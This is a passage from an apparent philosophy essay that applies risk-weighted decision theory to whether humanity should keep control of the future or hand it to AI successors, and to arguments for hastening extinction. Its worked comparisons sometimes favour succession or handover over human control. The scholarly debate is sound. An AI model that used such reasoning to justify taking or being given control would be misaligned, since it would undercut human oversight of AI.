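If s is the same for both options, the first term of the formula is also the same, so it cancels when we compare them. This happens with any risk function and however bad the suffering-filled future is. Changing that future's value from −100 to −1 million lowers both REUs by the same amount, so succession stays 7.95 ahead.

This is surprising, because REU is supposed to let people care about an option's worst outcome. The chooser does care about it, and would give up a great deal to make it less likely, but it is equally likely under both options.

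The principle is older than Buchak's theory. Green and Jullien (1988), in *Ordinal Independence in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, proposed as an axiom that if two gambles share a tail, changing that shared tail does not alter the preference between them. *Deriving Rank-Dependent Expected Utility Through Probabilistic Consistency* uses a similar condition that covers shared probabilities of the best outcomes as well as the worst. If humans and AI were equally likely to create a flourishing future, how good that future was wouldn't affect the comparison. The prospect of an extremely good future is a reason for succession only if AI would make that future more likely or better.

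Some of the case for caution remains when the tails are equal. To see how much, we keep succession's chance of misery at 5 per cent and its chance of emptiness at 30 per cent, and vary how the other 65 per cent divides between modest and flourishing futures. Human control has a 30 per cent chance of flourishing. The table gives the chance of flourishing that succession needs to be as good as human control.

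| Suffering tails | Needed under expected utility | Needed under r(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|
| None under human control, 5% under AI | 37% | 47% |
| 5% under both | 32% | 34% |

Caution raises the requirement by ten percentage points when only the AI-led future can go terribly wrong, but by only two when both futures can. It still adds two points because an empty future is more likely under AI, and a cautious chooser minds that. In the original version of this comparison, where succession has a 45 per cent chance of flourishing, she would need k above about 4.4 to prefer human control. With k that high, Sheila would take five certain birds over an even chance of a hundred. Buchak's rough limit for reasonable caution is 2.6, far below 4.4, so no reasonable amount of caution would lead her to prefer human control.

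Even if human control and AI control are equally likely to go terribly wrong, the suffering could be worse under one than the other. Suppose each had a 5 per cent chance of its worst future, but the AI's were worth −182, nearly twice as bad as humanity's. The two options would then be about equally good. If the AI's worst future were any worse than that, human control would be better, so caution about succession could still be justified. The AI's worst future could be that bad if its victims filled a galaxy while a cruel dictator's were mostly nearby. It might not be, relative to humanity's, if human cruelty made each victim's life much worse.

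### Does a shared tail change how cautious people should be?

Replacing misery with emptiness on both sides never affects the choice. Removing the shared tail altogether is different, because we then have to spread its 5 per cent over all the other outcomes. If we divide their probabilities by 0.95 so that they add up to 1, then with r(x) = x² human control is worth 16.1 and succession 24.9. These are 14.5 and 22.45 divided by 0.95², so succession is better by the same ratio as it was without counting the tail.

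The same thing happens with any function r(x) = xᵏ. A shared tail multiplies every other probability by 1 − s, which multiplies every other decision weight by (1 − s)ᵏ. Because this factor is the same for both options, the chooser ranks them as if the tail did not exist.

Only power risk functions have this property, as Diecidue, Schmidt and Zank (2008) proved in *Parametric Weighting Functions*, so it doesn't follow from Buchak's rule alone. They start from general conditions on preferences, including that if two gambles offer the same chance of doing at least as well as some outcome, changing that shared chance doesn't affect which gamble a person prefers. They then add that a person who is indifferent between two gambles stays indifferent when, in both gambles, the same proportion of every better outcome's probability moves to the worst outcome. Together, these conditions imply a rank-dependent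 rule like Buchak's with a risk function of the form xᵏ.

Exponential functions give a slightly different result. They have the form r(x) = (eᶜˣ − 1)/(eᶜ − 1), where a larger positive c means more caution. A chooser with c of about 2.2 values an even chance of 100 birds at 25 birds, as a chooser with r(x) = x² does, and ranks the options in all three comparisons in the same order. But a shared tail with probability s makes her treat the rest of the gamble as if c were (1 − s)c. A 5 per cent tail reduces her caution there to that of someone who values the even chance at 26 birds, and a 50 per cent tail reduces it to that of someone who values it at 37.

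For an exponential chooser, then, a shared chance of disaster weakens the case for caution about everything else, though only slightly if the chance is small. There is some evidence that people react in this direction. Diecidue and colleagues describe another pair of choices from Allais, in which most people prefer a certain million dollars to an 80 per cent chance of five million, but prefer a 4 per cent chance of five million to a 5 per cent chance of one million. The second choice is the first with a 95 per cent chance of nothing mixed into both options.

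No power function allows this pattern. The larger prize is 80 per cent as likely as the smaller one in both choices, so a power function gives it 0.8ᵏ times the smaller prize's weight in both. The exponential function with c of about 2.2 does allow the pattern, if five million dollars is worth between 1.26 and 1.67 times as much to the person as one million. This suggests that many people would become less cautious about succession if they thought misery was possible either way. However, a 5 per cent chance of misery is a much smaller change than a 95 per cent chance of nothing, and people may think differently about the torment of billions than about losing a prize.

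People also don't reliably ignore the badness of a shared tail. Wu (1994) tested Green and Jullien's axiom in *An Empirical Test of Ordinal Independence* and found systematic violations, with some rates above 50 per cent. He suggests that people cancel an outcome shared by both gambles only when they can easily see that it is shared. Since every rank-dependent theory requires the axiom, the violations count against such theories as descriptions of how people choose. They don't show that someone who wants to follow Buchak's rule should violate the axiom.

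If Wu's explanation is right, intuitions about succession may be especially unreliable. A dictator's prisons and an AI's suffering workers look like different outcomes, even if they are equally bad and equally likely. Someone picturing the AI's workers could easily count them against succession and forget about the prisons.

### When one tail is larger

The difference between the tails matters instead of their overall size. Writing sₕ for the human tail and sₐ for the AI's, and D for how far the suffering-filled future lies below the empty one, the tails count against succession by:

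D × [r(1 − sₕ) − r(1 − sₐ)]

With r(x) = xᵏ and small tails, this is about k × (sₐ − sₕ) × D. Expected utility gives the same expression without the k, so a chooser with k = 2 gives the difference about twice the weight that expected utility does. The approximation gets worse as the tails grow. With k = 2 and D = 100, a gap of five percentage points lowers succession's relative value by 9.75 when the tails are 0 and 5 per cent, but by 8.75 when they are 10 and 15 per cent.

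Before we count the tails, succession's REU is 7.95 higher than human control's for a chooser with r(x) = x², so she prefers human control only if the AI's larger tail more than cancels this lead. If D is 100 and humans have no tail, this happens once the AI's tail exceeds 4.1 per cent. The threshold rises to 9.3 per cent with a human tail of 5 per cent, and to 14.5 per cent with a human tail of 10 per cent. So the AI's tail has to be four to five percentage points larger than the human tail. The larger-tails comparison only just meets this condition, which is why the REUs are so close.

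A smaller gap can be enough if the suffering-filled future is worse. The next table keeps the flourishing future's value at 100 and the AI's tail probability at 5 per cent.

| Human tail | How bad misery must be for the cautious chooser to prefer human control |
|---|---|
| 0% | Worse than −82 |
| 4% | Worse than −416 |
| 4.9% | Worse than −4,182 |
| 5% | No value is bad enough |
| 6% | No value is bad enough, and worse values favour succession more |

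Someone who believes that extreme suffering could be thousands of times as bad as flourishing is good should therefore prefer whichever side is less likely to produce it, almost regardless of anything else. This holds even without a risk function, since expected utility also favours human control in the AI-only comparison once misery is worse than −240. Caution only changes the threshold to −82, so less severe misery is enough to favour human control.

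This makes the choice depend on the quantity we know least about. Between the last two rows of the table, the human tail changes by one percentage point, and the effect of making misery worse goes from neutral to favouring succession. No research comes close to estimating either tail that precisely. People who give overwhelming priority to avoiding the worst futures can't tell which side that priority favours until they have a view about which tail is larger, even if they feel it makes them cautious about AI.

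### When an empty future ranks above both

In the larger-tails comparison, both options have positive expected utilities and negative REUs. An expected utility maximiser would therefore prefer either option to a future that was certain to be empty, while the cautious chooser would prefer the empty future if it were available.

In this case, human control is not the best of the three options at any level of caution. Succession ranks first until k reaches about 1.82, which is the same figure as before only by coincidence. Above that, certain emptiness ranks first. Human control overtakes succession at about k = 1.91, but by then both are worse than emptiness.

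The equal-tails comparison follows the same pattern with a higher threshold, with emptiness overtaking succession at about k = 2.74. Human control ranks first only when its tail is small. For a chooser with r(x) = x², human control ranks above emptiness if its tail is below about 7.5 per cent. Succession ranks above emptiness with a tail of up to about 11.9 per cent, because its larger chance of flourishing offsets more risk.

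Larger extremes strengthen the preference for an empty future here. With misery at −1,000 and flourishing at 1,000, human control with a 10 per cent tail is worth −94.5 and succession with a 15 per cent tail is worth −72.8. Succession now ranks above human control, but both are much further below zero than before.

A person can accept Buchak's rule and these values without believing that the tails are anywhere near 10 per cent. But someone who argues against succession by describing how easily a powerful civilisation could fill the future with suffering should check whether the argument depends on AI being in charge. If it applies equally to human civilisation, it raises the probability of both tails and gives no reason to prefer human control to succession.

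### Human extinction is not the same as an empty future

Pettigrew's model gives human extinction a single value close to zero, which works only if nothing that matters morally would come after humanity. But the lives of AI successors could go extremely well or extremely badly.

| Future | If humans survive | If humans die out |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | People live very well, perhaps under AI rule | AI successors live very well |
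| Modest | A comfortable civilisation does little with its opportunities | A small population of fairly contented AIs replaces it |
| Empty | Impossible, since human lives go well or badly | Nobody is left, or only unfeeling machines are |
| Suffering-filled | A tyrant or an AI torments people or digital minds | AI successors suffer, or create other minds that do |

Torres, using Vox's definition, criticises AI successionists, who would hand over the world to AI even if humans went extinct. They hope for the flourishing future in the right-hand column, while people who fear extinction by AI usually have the empty future in mind. Both groups are talking about human extinction, but if all minds count equally, the flourishing future is the best outcome and the empty one is worth nothing.

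Human survival doesn't rule out disaster either. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note that advanced AI might disempower humanity without driving it extinct. The AI developer who told Teslo that permanent disempowerment would be much better than everybody dying was presumably imagining a benevolent ruler, but disempowerment under a cruel one could be much worse than extinction.

Suppose the cautious chooser in the larger-tails comparison assumes that human extinction would leave an empty future. She values human control at −4.5 and an empty future at 0, so she concludes that extinction by AI would be better than human control. But if the AI that killed everyone had a 10 per cent chance of filling the future with suffering, and otherwise left it empty, the value would be −19. Extinction by AI would be better than human control only if the chance of suffering afterwards were below about 2.3 per cent,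 so scoring every case of human extinction as 0 could lead her to the wrong choice.

Other civilisations raise a similar problem. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine, in an example they call unrealistic, a nearby planet whose inhabitants have a 70 per cent chance of utopia, worth 100, and a 30 per cent chance of dystopia, worth −100. If humanity went extinct immediately, the other planet would still face that gamble. With r(x) = x², the gamble is worth (0.51 × −100) + (0.49 × 100) = −2, so even painless human extinction would not give a cautious chooser the guaranteed zero she wanted.

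### What someone would have to believe about the tails

Risk aversion about suffering supports human control only if succession makes the worst futures more likely or worse, and by enough to outweigh its benefits. With the numbers used here, succession would have to make those futures at least four percentage points more likely, or nearly twice as bad if they are equally likely. It isn't enough to believe that an AI might create vast suffering, or even that this is the most important risk in the world.

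Uncertainty about which tail is larger doesn't favour either future. Buchak's rule uses the overall probability of each outcome, so a person who thinks the AI's tail is equally likely to be 1 or 9 per cent should treat it as 5 per cent. If she is equally unsure about the human tail, the two cancel. Fear of misery can favour one future only if she has some reason, however weak, to think the other's tail is larger.

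Davidson's essay for Forethought contains reasons of both kinds. The wider range of possible AI values could make both wonderful and terrible futures more likely under AI, as in the comparison where only AI has a tail. But human cruelty could make the tails equal or the human one larger. Human rulers might also cause disasters by mishandling threats and commitments, though Davidson allows that those who followed AI advice could avoid these mistakes.

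If the human tail were larger, a cautious chooser would have an extra reason to favour succession. With a 5 per cent tail under human control and none under AI, human control would be worth 4.75 and succession 22.45. Risk aversion doesn't inherently favour human rule, even for people who find it familiar and succession frightening, because Buchak's rule gives extra weight only to worse outcomes, not to unfamiliar ones.

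Anyone who favors human control also has to think it would last. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he has seen to letting AI take charge is either worse or severely unstable. If he is right, an attempt to keep control might end in a takeover on worse terms than a planned handover.

If stable human control had no suffering tail and a planned handover had the AI's 5 per cent tail, keeping control would be worth 14.5 and the handover 12.7. But suppose there were also an 8 per cent chance that humans would lose control anyway, to an AI with the 15 per cent tail from the larger-tails comparison. The overall human tail would be only 1.2 per cent, but the value of trying to keep control would fall to 12.6, just below that of the handover. A small risk of losing control later can therefore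 remove the advantage of keeping it now. Not building superintelligence would avoid this risk, if governments and companies could make such a decision last.

Caution about succession can also rest on the possibility that the successors feel nothing. If the equal-tails comparison is changed to include a 50 per cent chance that they feel nothing and create no minds that do, succession's chance of every future except the empty one halves. Its tail falls to 2.5 per cent, half as large as the human one, and its expected utility falls from 42 to 21, against 30 for human control. With r(x) = x², succession is worth 0.7 and human control 4.75. Human control is now better under both rules, even though it is more likely to lead to misery. Only a chooser with k above about 2.8 would prefer succession, and the reason would be that the successors might be incapable of suffering.

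## Would ending humanity, or waiting, reduce the risk of a terrible future?

In the comparison with the largest suffering tails, the cautious chooser preferred a future certain to be empty to both human control and succession. In practice, people can only make some futures a little more likely and others a little less. Someone who accepts all of Pettigrew's premises therefore still has to work out which actions would make a suffering-filled future less likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that hastening extinction would do so. They also reject deferring to other people's attitudes to risk, especially when those people don't exist yet.

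### Working against the causes of misery

Pettigrew's philanthropist has three options. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add a fourth, working directly against whatever could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. When this succeeds, it moves probability from the suffering-filled future to the modest and flourishing ones, whereas hastening extinction moves some probability to extinction.

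Direct work is better than ending humanity under any risk function if both reduce the chance of misery by the same amount. Moving a 1 per cent chance from misery to extinction raises the probability of doing at least as well as extinction. Moving it to the modest future instead raises that probability equally, and also raises the probability of doing at least as well as the modest future. A higher probability never gets a lower decision weight, so no step in the REU sum is smaller with direct work, and one is larger if r is strictly increasing.

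This assumes the modest future is better than an empty one. On a critical-level view that puts modest lives below the critical level, moving the probability to extinction would be better, unless the direct work led to a flourishing future.

Direct work can be better than the Quiet End Foundation even if it reduces the chance of misery by less. On Pettigrew's numbers, with r(x) = x¹·⁵, the Foundation gains 15.2 million units by making misery less likely, but it also makes better futures less likely, which cuts the gain to 8.9 million. Direct work doesn't make better futures less likely, so it would still be better if it were only 60 per cent as effective at reducing the chance of misery. For someone with r(x) = x², it would have to be about 90 per cent as effective.

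Direct work would only have to reduce the chance of a terrible future by 1 part in 170,000 in the first case and 1 part in 110,000 in the second. Nobody knows how much any sum of money would change a 1 in 10 million chance, though these reductions sound easy to achieve. Pettigrew considered spending on a better future, but he assumed that both charities would do it, so he never compared it with hastening extinction.

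A supporter of extinction could reply that threats recur. People who prevented a permanent tyranny this century might have to prevent another in each of the next ten million centuries, while extinction only has to happen once. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge this reply. The reply is weaker if a few decisions about powerful AI would settle the long-run future, because good decisions would then last as long as bad ones. Direct work also helps people who are alive now, so it has some value even if its effects eventually fade.

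### Why attempts at extinction could backfire

Real attempts to end humanity would go much less smoothly than the Quiet End Foundation's. Voluntary extinction would need everyone's cooperation, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh report that even Les Knight, who founded a movement for it, is resigned to failure. The two writers expect realistic attempts to involve violence and to increase the risk of a long miserable future. An attempt that fell short of extinction could leave the survivors poorer, more hostile to one another and less able to prevent tyranny. Knutsson notes more generally that measures against one risk of this kind can increase another.

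Advanced AI is one of their examples, because someone who welcomed it in the hope of an empty future could get a cruel and permanent ruler instead.

Even a very small chance that an attempt to end humanity would lead to a suffering-filled future undoes the argument for extinction. On Pettigrew's numbers, with r(x) = x¹·⁵, an attempt would stop being worthwhile if it led to such a future once for every 17 million times it led to extinction. Greater risk aversion, with r(x) = x², raises that limit only to once for every 11 million. Nobody could be confident that the risk was that small.

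The limit is so strict partly because Pettigrew uses such a small probability of a future of misery. Someone who thinks misery is already fairly likely can accept a larger risk of backfiring. In the comparison where human control had a 10 per cent chance of leading to misery, extinction was better only if the chance of misery afterwards was below about 2.3 per cent. That limit is much looser, but still demanding for an act that would probably involve violence and would leave nobody to correct its effects.

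Neither reply shows that Pettigrew ranked his options wrongly. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow that extinction sooner might be better than extinction later if those were the options, but they say people have different options.

### Why free information never hurts under expected utility

People could wait instead of ending humanity or handing over control. Waiting would give them time to learn how good the future is likely to be, and might give them new abilities, such as preventing disasters elsewhere in the universe. Someone who maximises expected utility has no reason to refuse either benefit if it has no drawbacks.

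In the case of information, this follows from a theorem that Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces to the philosopher Janina Hosiasson's work of 1931. Suppose that free evidence will truthfully tell a person which of several exclusive possibilities is true, and that she will update her probabilities in the standard way. Then looking at the evidence before deciding has at least as much expected utility as deciding at once, and more if the evidence might show that her original choice was no longer the best.

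This isn't obvious, because true information can lead people to worse choices. In Pettigrew's example, staying indoors is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. If the three kinds of weather are equally likely, going out has an expected utility of 7, so it is better to stay in. But a person who learned that it wouldn't rain would go out, because the expected utility of going out would rise to 10. If it turned out to be windy, she would get 6 instead of the 8 she would have got by staying in.

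A forecast of only whether it will rain is still worth having. With it, she would get 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 8 in rain, because she would stay in when rain was forecast. Her average would be 9.3. Under expected utility, the possibility of being misled never outweighs the possibility of being helped.

Free extra options can't harm an expected utility maximiser either, because she uses a new option only if that raises her expected utility.

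### How a cautious chooser can prefer not to know

REU doesn't guarantee any of this. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) explain in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* that anyone with the common Allais preferences will sometimes want to avoid free evidence, if at each stage she chooses whatever looks best at the time.

In the Allais choices, a chooser with r(x) = x² preferred gamble B, a certain million dollars, to gamble A, which might pay five million but pays nothing on ticket 100. Suppose somebody offers to tell her whether her ticket is one of the first 89. If it is, A and B pay the same. If it isn't, A gives her a 10 in 11 chance of five million dollars. With the same values as before, that chance is worth 2 × (10/11)² = 1.65, against 1 for B, so she will switch to A.

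She can foresee this. Accepting the information amounts to choosing A, because she will get A's prizes with A's original probabilities. She currently prefers B to A, so she would pay a small amount to avoid finding out.

Buchak (2010) defends this behaviour in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*. If the chooser holds ticket 100, the true information that her ticket is above 89 misleads her. It makes five million dollars look very likely, so she takes the gamble, which pays her nothing. Buchak argues that for some people the possible gains from better evidence do not outweigh this risk.

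The philosopher Arif Ahmed, reviewing Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, finds the defence hard to accept. He considers a case in which A's prize on the first 89 tickets is a dollar larger. Whatever the chooser learns, she will then prefer A to B and be glad she found out, yet beforehand she would pay to remain ignorant. Ahmed finds it strange for her to avoid the question when she knows she would be glad to have learned either answer. Buchak replies that the chooser judges from different positions before and after learning, and that neither position is better than the other.

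### The two-planet example

Extra options create a harder problem for REU. In Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's example of the nearby planet, that planet and humanity's face the same gamble, a 30 per cent chance of dystopia and a 70 per cent chance of utopia, and both would turn out the same way. A planet without a civilisation is worth 0, and the total value is the sum of the two planets' values.

With r(x) = x², leaving both civilisations alone is worth −4, so a cautious chooser would prefer no civilisation on either planet. For now, humanity can't reach the other planet. If it ends its own civilisation immediately, the other planet's gamble remains, and that gamble is worth −2. If it waits, there is a 50 per cent chance that new technology will let it first prevent a civilisation from arising there and then end its own.

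The chooser's rule ranks waiting much lower, even though waiting seems clearly better. Waiting might give her exactly what she wants, and otherwise it leaves the other planet's prospects unchanged.

| Other planet | Value | Probability without waiting | Weight | Probability with waiting | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dystopia | −100 | 30% | 0.51 | 15% | 0.2775 |
| No civilisation | 0 | 0% | 0 | 50% | 0.60 |
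| Utopia | 100 | 70% | 0.49 | 35% | 0.1225 |
| REU | | | −2 | | −15.5 |

Waiting halves the probabilities of both dystopia and utopia and moves the other half of each to the new middle outcome. Because the chooser squares the probability of utopia, halving it divides utopia's weight by four. The weight of dystopia falls by slightly less than half. The smaller chance of dystopia therefore adds 23.25 to the value of the gamble, but the smaller chance of utopia subtracts 36.75, so the value falls by 13.5.

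An expected utility maximiser would value the gamble at 40 per planet and leave both civilisations alone. The ability to reach the other planet would be worth nothing to her, but it wouldn't make waiting any worse.

The example also works with chances other than 50 per cent. With r(x) = x², waiting is worse than acting at once unless the technology is more than about 96.6 per cent likely to work. But the result depends on how cautious the chooser is. With r(x) = xᵏ and k below about 1.94, she thinks the gamble is worth taking, so she wouldn't end either civilisation. With k above about 3.3, she cares so little about utopia that waiting becomes better. Every k between about 1.94 and about 2.6, Buchak's rough limit for reasonable caution, produces the odd result.

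Buchak's defence of avoiding information doesn't cover this case. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that waiting for the new option can't mislead the chooser. She would learn whether the technology worked, but nothing about whether the planet was heading for dystopia or utopia, so her probabilities for them would stay at 30 and 70 per cent. Using the option has a 70 per cent chance of preventing a utopia, so a defender of REU could answer that the option is dangerous in itself. But the chooser would know that when she used it, and would use it anyway.

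The example also shows how fear of suffering differs from fear of risk. Someone who only wanted to prevent suffering would wait, because waiting halves the chance of dystopia on the other planet. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people who fully grasped all the suffering on Earth would annihilate the planet and others like it if they could. A risk-avoidant supporter of extinction might have to disagree about the other planets. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a strong reason to give up REU.

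### Postponing a handover to AI

The case for delaying an irreversible decision about AI is largely that it keeps options open. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a dangerous technology both by developing it and by waiting. In the model, restraint now lets the society stop later if it discovers that going further would be too dangerous. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* similarly proposes keeping options open during a limited handover, in which AI systems would deal with urgent risks while people stayed in control of long-run decisions about values.

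An expected utility maximiser can treat these options as beneficial, or at worst harmless, if keeping them requires no sacrifice, but a risk-avoidant chooser has to consider how she expects people to use them.

In an invented example, permanent human control would certainly lead to a modest future, worth 10, while a handover would lead to either flourishing, worth 100, or misery, worth −100. Ten years of tests have an even chance of a favourable result. A handover has a 75 per cent chance of flourishing after a favourable result, but only 25 per cent after an unfavourable one. The chooser's risk function is r(x) = x².

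| Decision today | Misery | Modest | Flourishing | Expected utility | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over now | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 | −50 |
| Test, and hand over if the result is favourable | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% | 30 | −3.1 |
| Rule out a handover permanently | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10 | 10 |

Expected utility clearly favours testing. The cautious chooser prefers testing to handing over now, but she would rather rule out a handover permanently than see the test results. She knows that after a favourable result she would go ahead, because a handover would then be worth 12.5 to her and human control only 10. But today she thinks the plan as a whole is too risky.

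This happens only if the tests are moderately informative. If a favourable result put the chance of flourishing below about 74 per cent, she would keep human control anyway, so testing would do no harm. If it put the chance above about 85 per cent, testing would be better than a permanent ban. Between these figures, a favourable result would persuade her to give up human control, even though she now prefers a permanent ban to testing.

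Caution can also favour handing over sooner. Suppose that a handover will happen eventually unless people find a stable way to keep control, and that it has a 30 per cent chance of misery and a 70 per cent chance of flourishing whenever it happens. As on the other planet, this gamble is worth −2. Stable human control would be worth 10, but waiting for an even chance of achieving it is worth −9.5, so the chooser would hand over now. She would wait only if that chance were above about 78 per cent.

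In both cases, the problem comes from what she expects to do later. Ye argues in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that more evidence never hurts someone who is certain to follow the plan that looked best before the evidence arrived. In the testing example, that plan is to keep human control whatever the tests show, which makes the tests harmless but also useless. In the other example, the plan is to hand over to AI even if people have found a way to keep control. Campbell-Moore and Salow say that this approach rescues the value of evidence "somewhat trivially".

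It would also be hard to carry out. Ye suggests that the debate over sticking to earlier plans may depend on whether a person is a single agent over time or a series of agents with separate interests. A government that lasts for decades looks more like a series, and its later members may see no reason to follow a plan they would reject.

Waiting also has ordinary drawbacks that matter under any decision rule. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early pause in AI development for safety research with an equally long pause later. Pausing later allows researchers to use stronger models, which can make their work more productive, and leaves less time for their findings to become outdated. But it also leaves the earlier stages of development unprotected, and some hazards continue during the pause. In the paper's main scenario, it is best to pause early even if advances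 in AI triple the productivity of safety research, though this isn't always so.

Finally, an option is valuable only if somebody will use it well. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes Lukas Gloor, who objects to the claim that preventing extinction should be a top priority because our descendants will be better placed to decide what to do. He gives this consideration some weight, but much less than people often do. In the worst futures, a tyrant or an indifferent AI is likely to be making the decisions, and neither would stop the suffering just because it could.

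## Whose attitude to risk should guide a choice made for others?

So far, the chooser has applied her own risk function to the total value of the world. But a decision about AI succession would affect billions of people, some more willing to take risks than she is and some less, and it isn't obvious that her attitude to risk should decide what happens to them. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, points out that attitudes to risk matter most when nobody can repeat the gamble and when its worst outcomes are far worse than the rest. Gambles on the long-run future meet both conditions.

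Someone choosing for others can have two reasons for caution. One is impartial risk aversion, which is caution about the total value of the world, whoever lives in it. The other is risk aversion on behalf of others, which is caution because the people affected might not accept the risk for themselves. A bold official choosing for timid citizens has no impartial risk aversion, but she might still owe them caution. If the official is timid and the citizens are bold, she has impartial risk aversion but might not owe them caution.

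Pettigrew's conclusion that moderately risk-averse people should favour hastening extinction requires only impartial risk aversion. His stronger conclusion, that bold people should favour it too, depends on the premise that people should be cautious when choosing for others.

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, distinguishes three rules for choosing on someone else's behalf. The chooser may be allowed to use any rational attitude to risk, required to use a particular one, or required to defer to the other person's. On Buchak's view, the chooser must defer to the other person's attitude when it is known and use a particular one when nobody knows it.

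### Buchak's default of caution

Under Buchak's Risk Principle, someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if she knows it. Otherwise, she should assume the person has the most risk-avoidant reasonable attitude. Caring only about the worst outcome doesn't count as reasonable, because it gives no weight to the chance of things going well.

The aim is to choose in a way that the other person couldn't fault. If the chooser takes only risks that every reasonable person would accept, someone who ends up with a bad outcome can't complain that the chooser was reckless. Buchak gives the example of a carpool driver who finds that her back seatbelts don't work. She would need her passengers' permission to drive them like that, but not to stop and fix the belts, even if this made them late and they would all have preferred to take the risk.

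Buchak admits that she can't explain why people may complain about too much risk but not about too much caution. She relies on how well this asymmetry fits the way we already choose for others. The carpool example makes the asymmetry easy to accept, because being late matters much less than being safe. If caution had deprived the passengers of a wonderful life instead of making them ten minutes late, they might well complain, and caution about succession could deprive people of a flourishing future.

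Buchak derives her Future Risk-Avoidance Principle from the Risk Principle. It says that choices that mainly affect a large group of future people should be very risk-avoidant. We don't know how future people will feel about risk, so we have to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude for each of them. We can't use our own attitudes instead, because future people haven't authorised us to decide for them and we have no reason to think we are a representative sample. Their preferences must count for at least as much as ours, because they are at least as numerous as we are and have more at stake.

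In her climate example, limiting carbon emissions cuts the chance of six degrees of warming from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Such warming is worth −10,000 to each future person and −1,000 to each present one. If it doesn't happen, everyone gets 500 without the limits and 0 with them. These are the resulting values:

| Rule | Future person, no limits | Future person, limits | Present person, no limits | Present person, limits |
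|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | −25 | −100 | 425 | −10 |
| REU with r(x) = x²·⁵ | −764 | −248 | 319 | −25 |

Under expected utility, everybody prefers no limits on emissions. If future people are as cautious as Buchak assumes, each of them prefers limits by 516, while a risk-neutral present person prefers no limits by 435. If the two groups are equally large and we add up these values, we should limit emissions. Buchak uses an exponent of 2.5, but a future person would prefer limits with any exponent above about 1.2.

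Buchak had in mind people living within about the next 200 years. Pettigrew's argument extends the same kind of reasoning to a billion years.

### How cautious is reasonable?

At Buchak's rough limit of five to one, the worse half of the outcomes gets five times the weight of the better half. This means 1 − r(0.5) = 5 × r(0.5), so r(0.5) = 1/6. For a power function, 0.5ᵏ = 1/6, which gives the k of about 2.6 used earlier. Sheila the birdwatcher would then consider seeing about 17 species for certain as good as an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

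Buchak calls these numbers very speculative. In support, she mentions research in which people choosing between medical outcomes for a group gave roughly this much weight to the worse-off half. That research is about fairness between people, so it is evidence about attitudes to risk only if the two are related. Buchak (2026) has since argued in a conference talk that taking a risk for another person is tightly connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people.

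Even if five to one is right, it fixes the risk function at only one point. The power function and an exponential function can both have r(0.5) = 1/6, but they weight small chances very differently. The exponential function gives a 1 per cent chance of the best outcome a weight of about 0.14 per cent, while the power function gives it about 0.0007 per cent, 200 times less. Buchak's limit therefore leaves open how much a small chance of a flourishing future should count, which was the most important factor in Pettigrew's extinction model.

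In the earlier comparisons between human control and succession, a chooser at this limit prefers human control if only the AI-led future has a suffering tail, but succession if both futures have a 5 per cent tail. So even if everyone affected is as risk-averse as is reasonable, that doesn't always favour keeping humans in charge.

### Pettigrew's hikers

Pettigrew supports giving cautious people extra weight with a story about eight mountaineers roped together. Their leader reaches a section where a fall would drag everyone down and injure them badly. The weather is changing, so she can't stop to ask the others. She knows they all agree on how good it would be to reach the summit, how bad an injury would be and how likely each is. But three of them are risk-averse enough to want to turn back, and five want to go on. Pettigrew thinks she should side with the three and turn back.

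Pettigrew agrees with Buchak that caution has a special claim, but thinks her principle is too strong. A chooser may know that someone enjoys risk without knowing how much, and it would be odd to treat that person as extremely timid. Buchak's principle would also rule out a risk if there were even a one in a million chance that the other person would reject it. Pettigrew doubts that even someone who did reject the risk could fault a choice based on such good evidence. Similarly, governments may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people think the dangers outweigh the benefits.

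Pettigrew's amended principle replaces the cautious default with an average. When choosing for one person, we should average the attitudes that person might have, taking account of how likely each is but giving extra weight to the more cautious ones. For a group, we should average the members' attitudes, again favouring the cautious. If we don't know who will be affected, we should do this for each possible population and then average the results in the same way. As an illustration, he suggests a weighted average of the individual risk functions:

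r(group) = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λₙrₙ

The weights, λ, add up to 1 and are larger for more risk-averse people.

Suppose the hikers' summit is worth 100, turning back 60 and a serious fall 0, with a 70 per cent chance of reaching the summit. The five bold hikers are risk-neutral and value going on at 70. The three cautious ones have r(x) = x² and value it at 49. If everyone has equal weight, the average value of going on is 62, so the leader should continue. If each cautious hiker counts twice, the average is 58.5 and she should turn back. The cautious hikers need to count about one and a half times as much as the others to change the decision. Pettigrew doesn't specify how much extra weight they should get.

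Pettigrew's conclusion about extinction requires giving risk-averse people a great deal of extra weight. If we take a weighted average of people's risk functions, the group's REU for any option is the same weighted average of their REUs. In his model, lowering the extinction risk raised REU by about 1,001 million units for a risk-neutral person and reduced it by about 18 million for someone with r(x) = x². If risk-neutral people had 2 per cent of the total weight and everyone else had r(x) = x², the group would favour lowering the risk. Pettigrew cites evidence that most people are risk-averse and expects this to continue, but with this kind of average his argument works only if nearly everybody is risk-averse or the exceptions count for almost nothing.

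If the group used the average exponent, 1.98, it would still favour extinction, which could save the argument. Pettigrew offers his formula only as an illustration, so he could use this average instead, but he would need a reason to prefer it other than the conclusion it supports.

### Attitudes to risk, or harm without consent?

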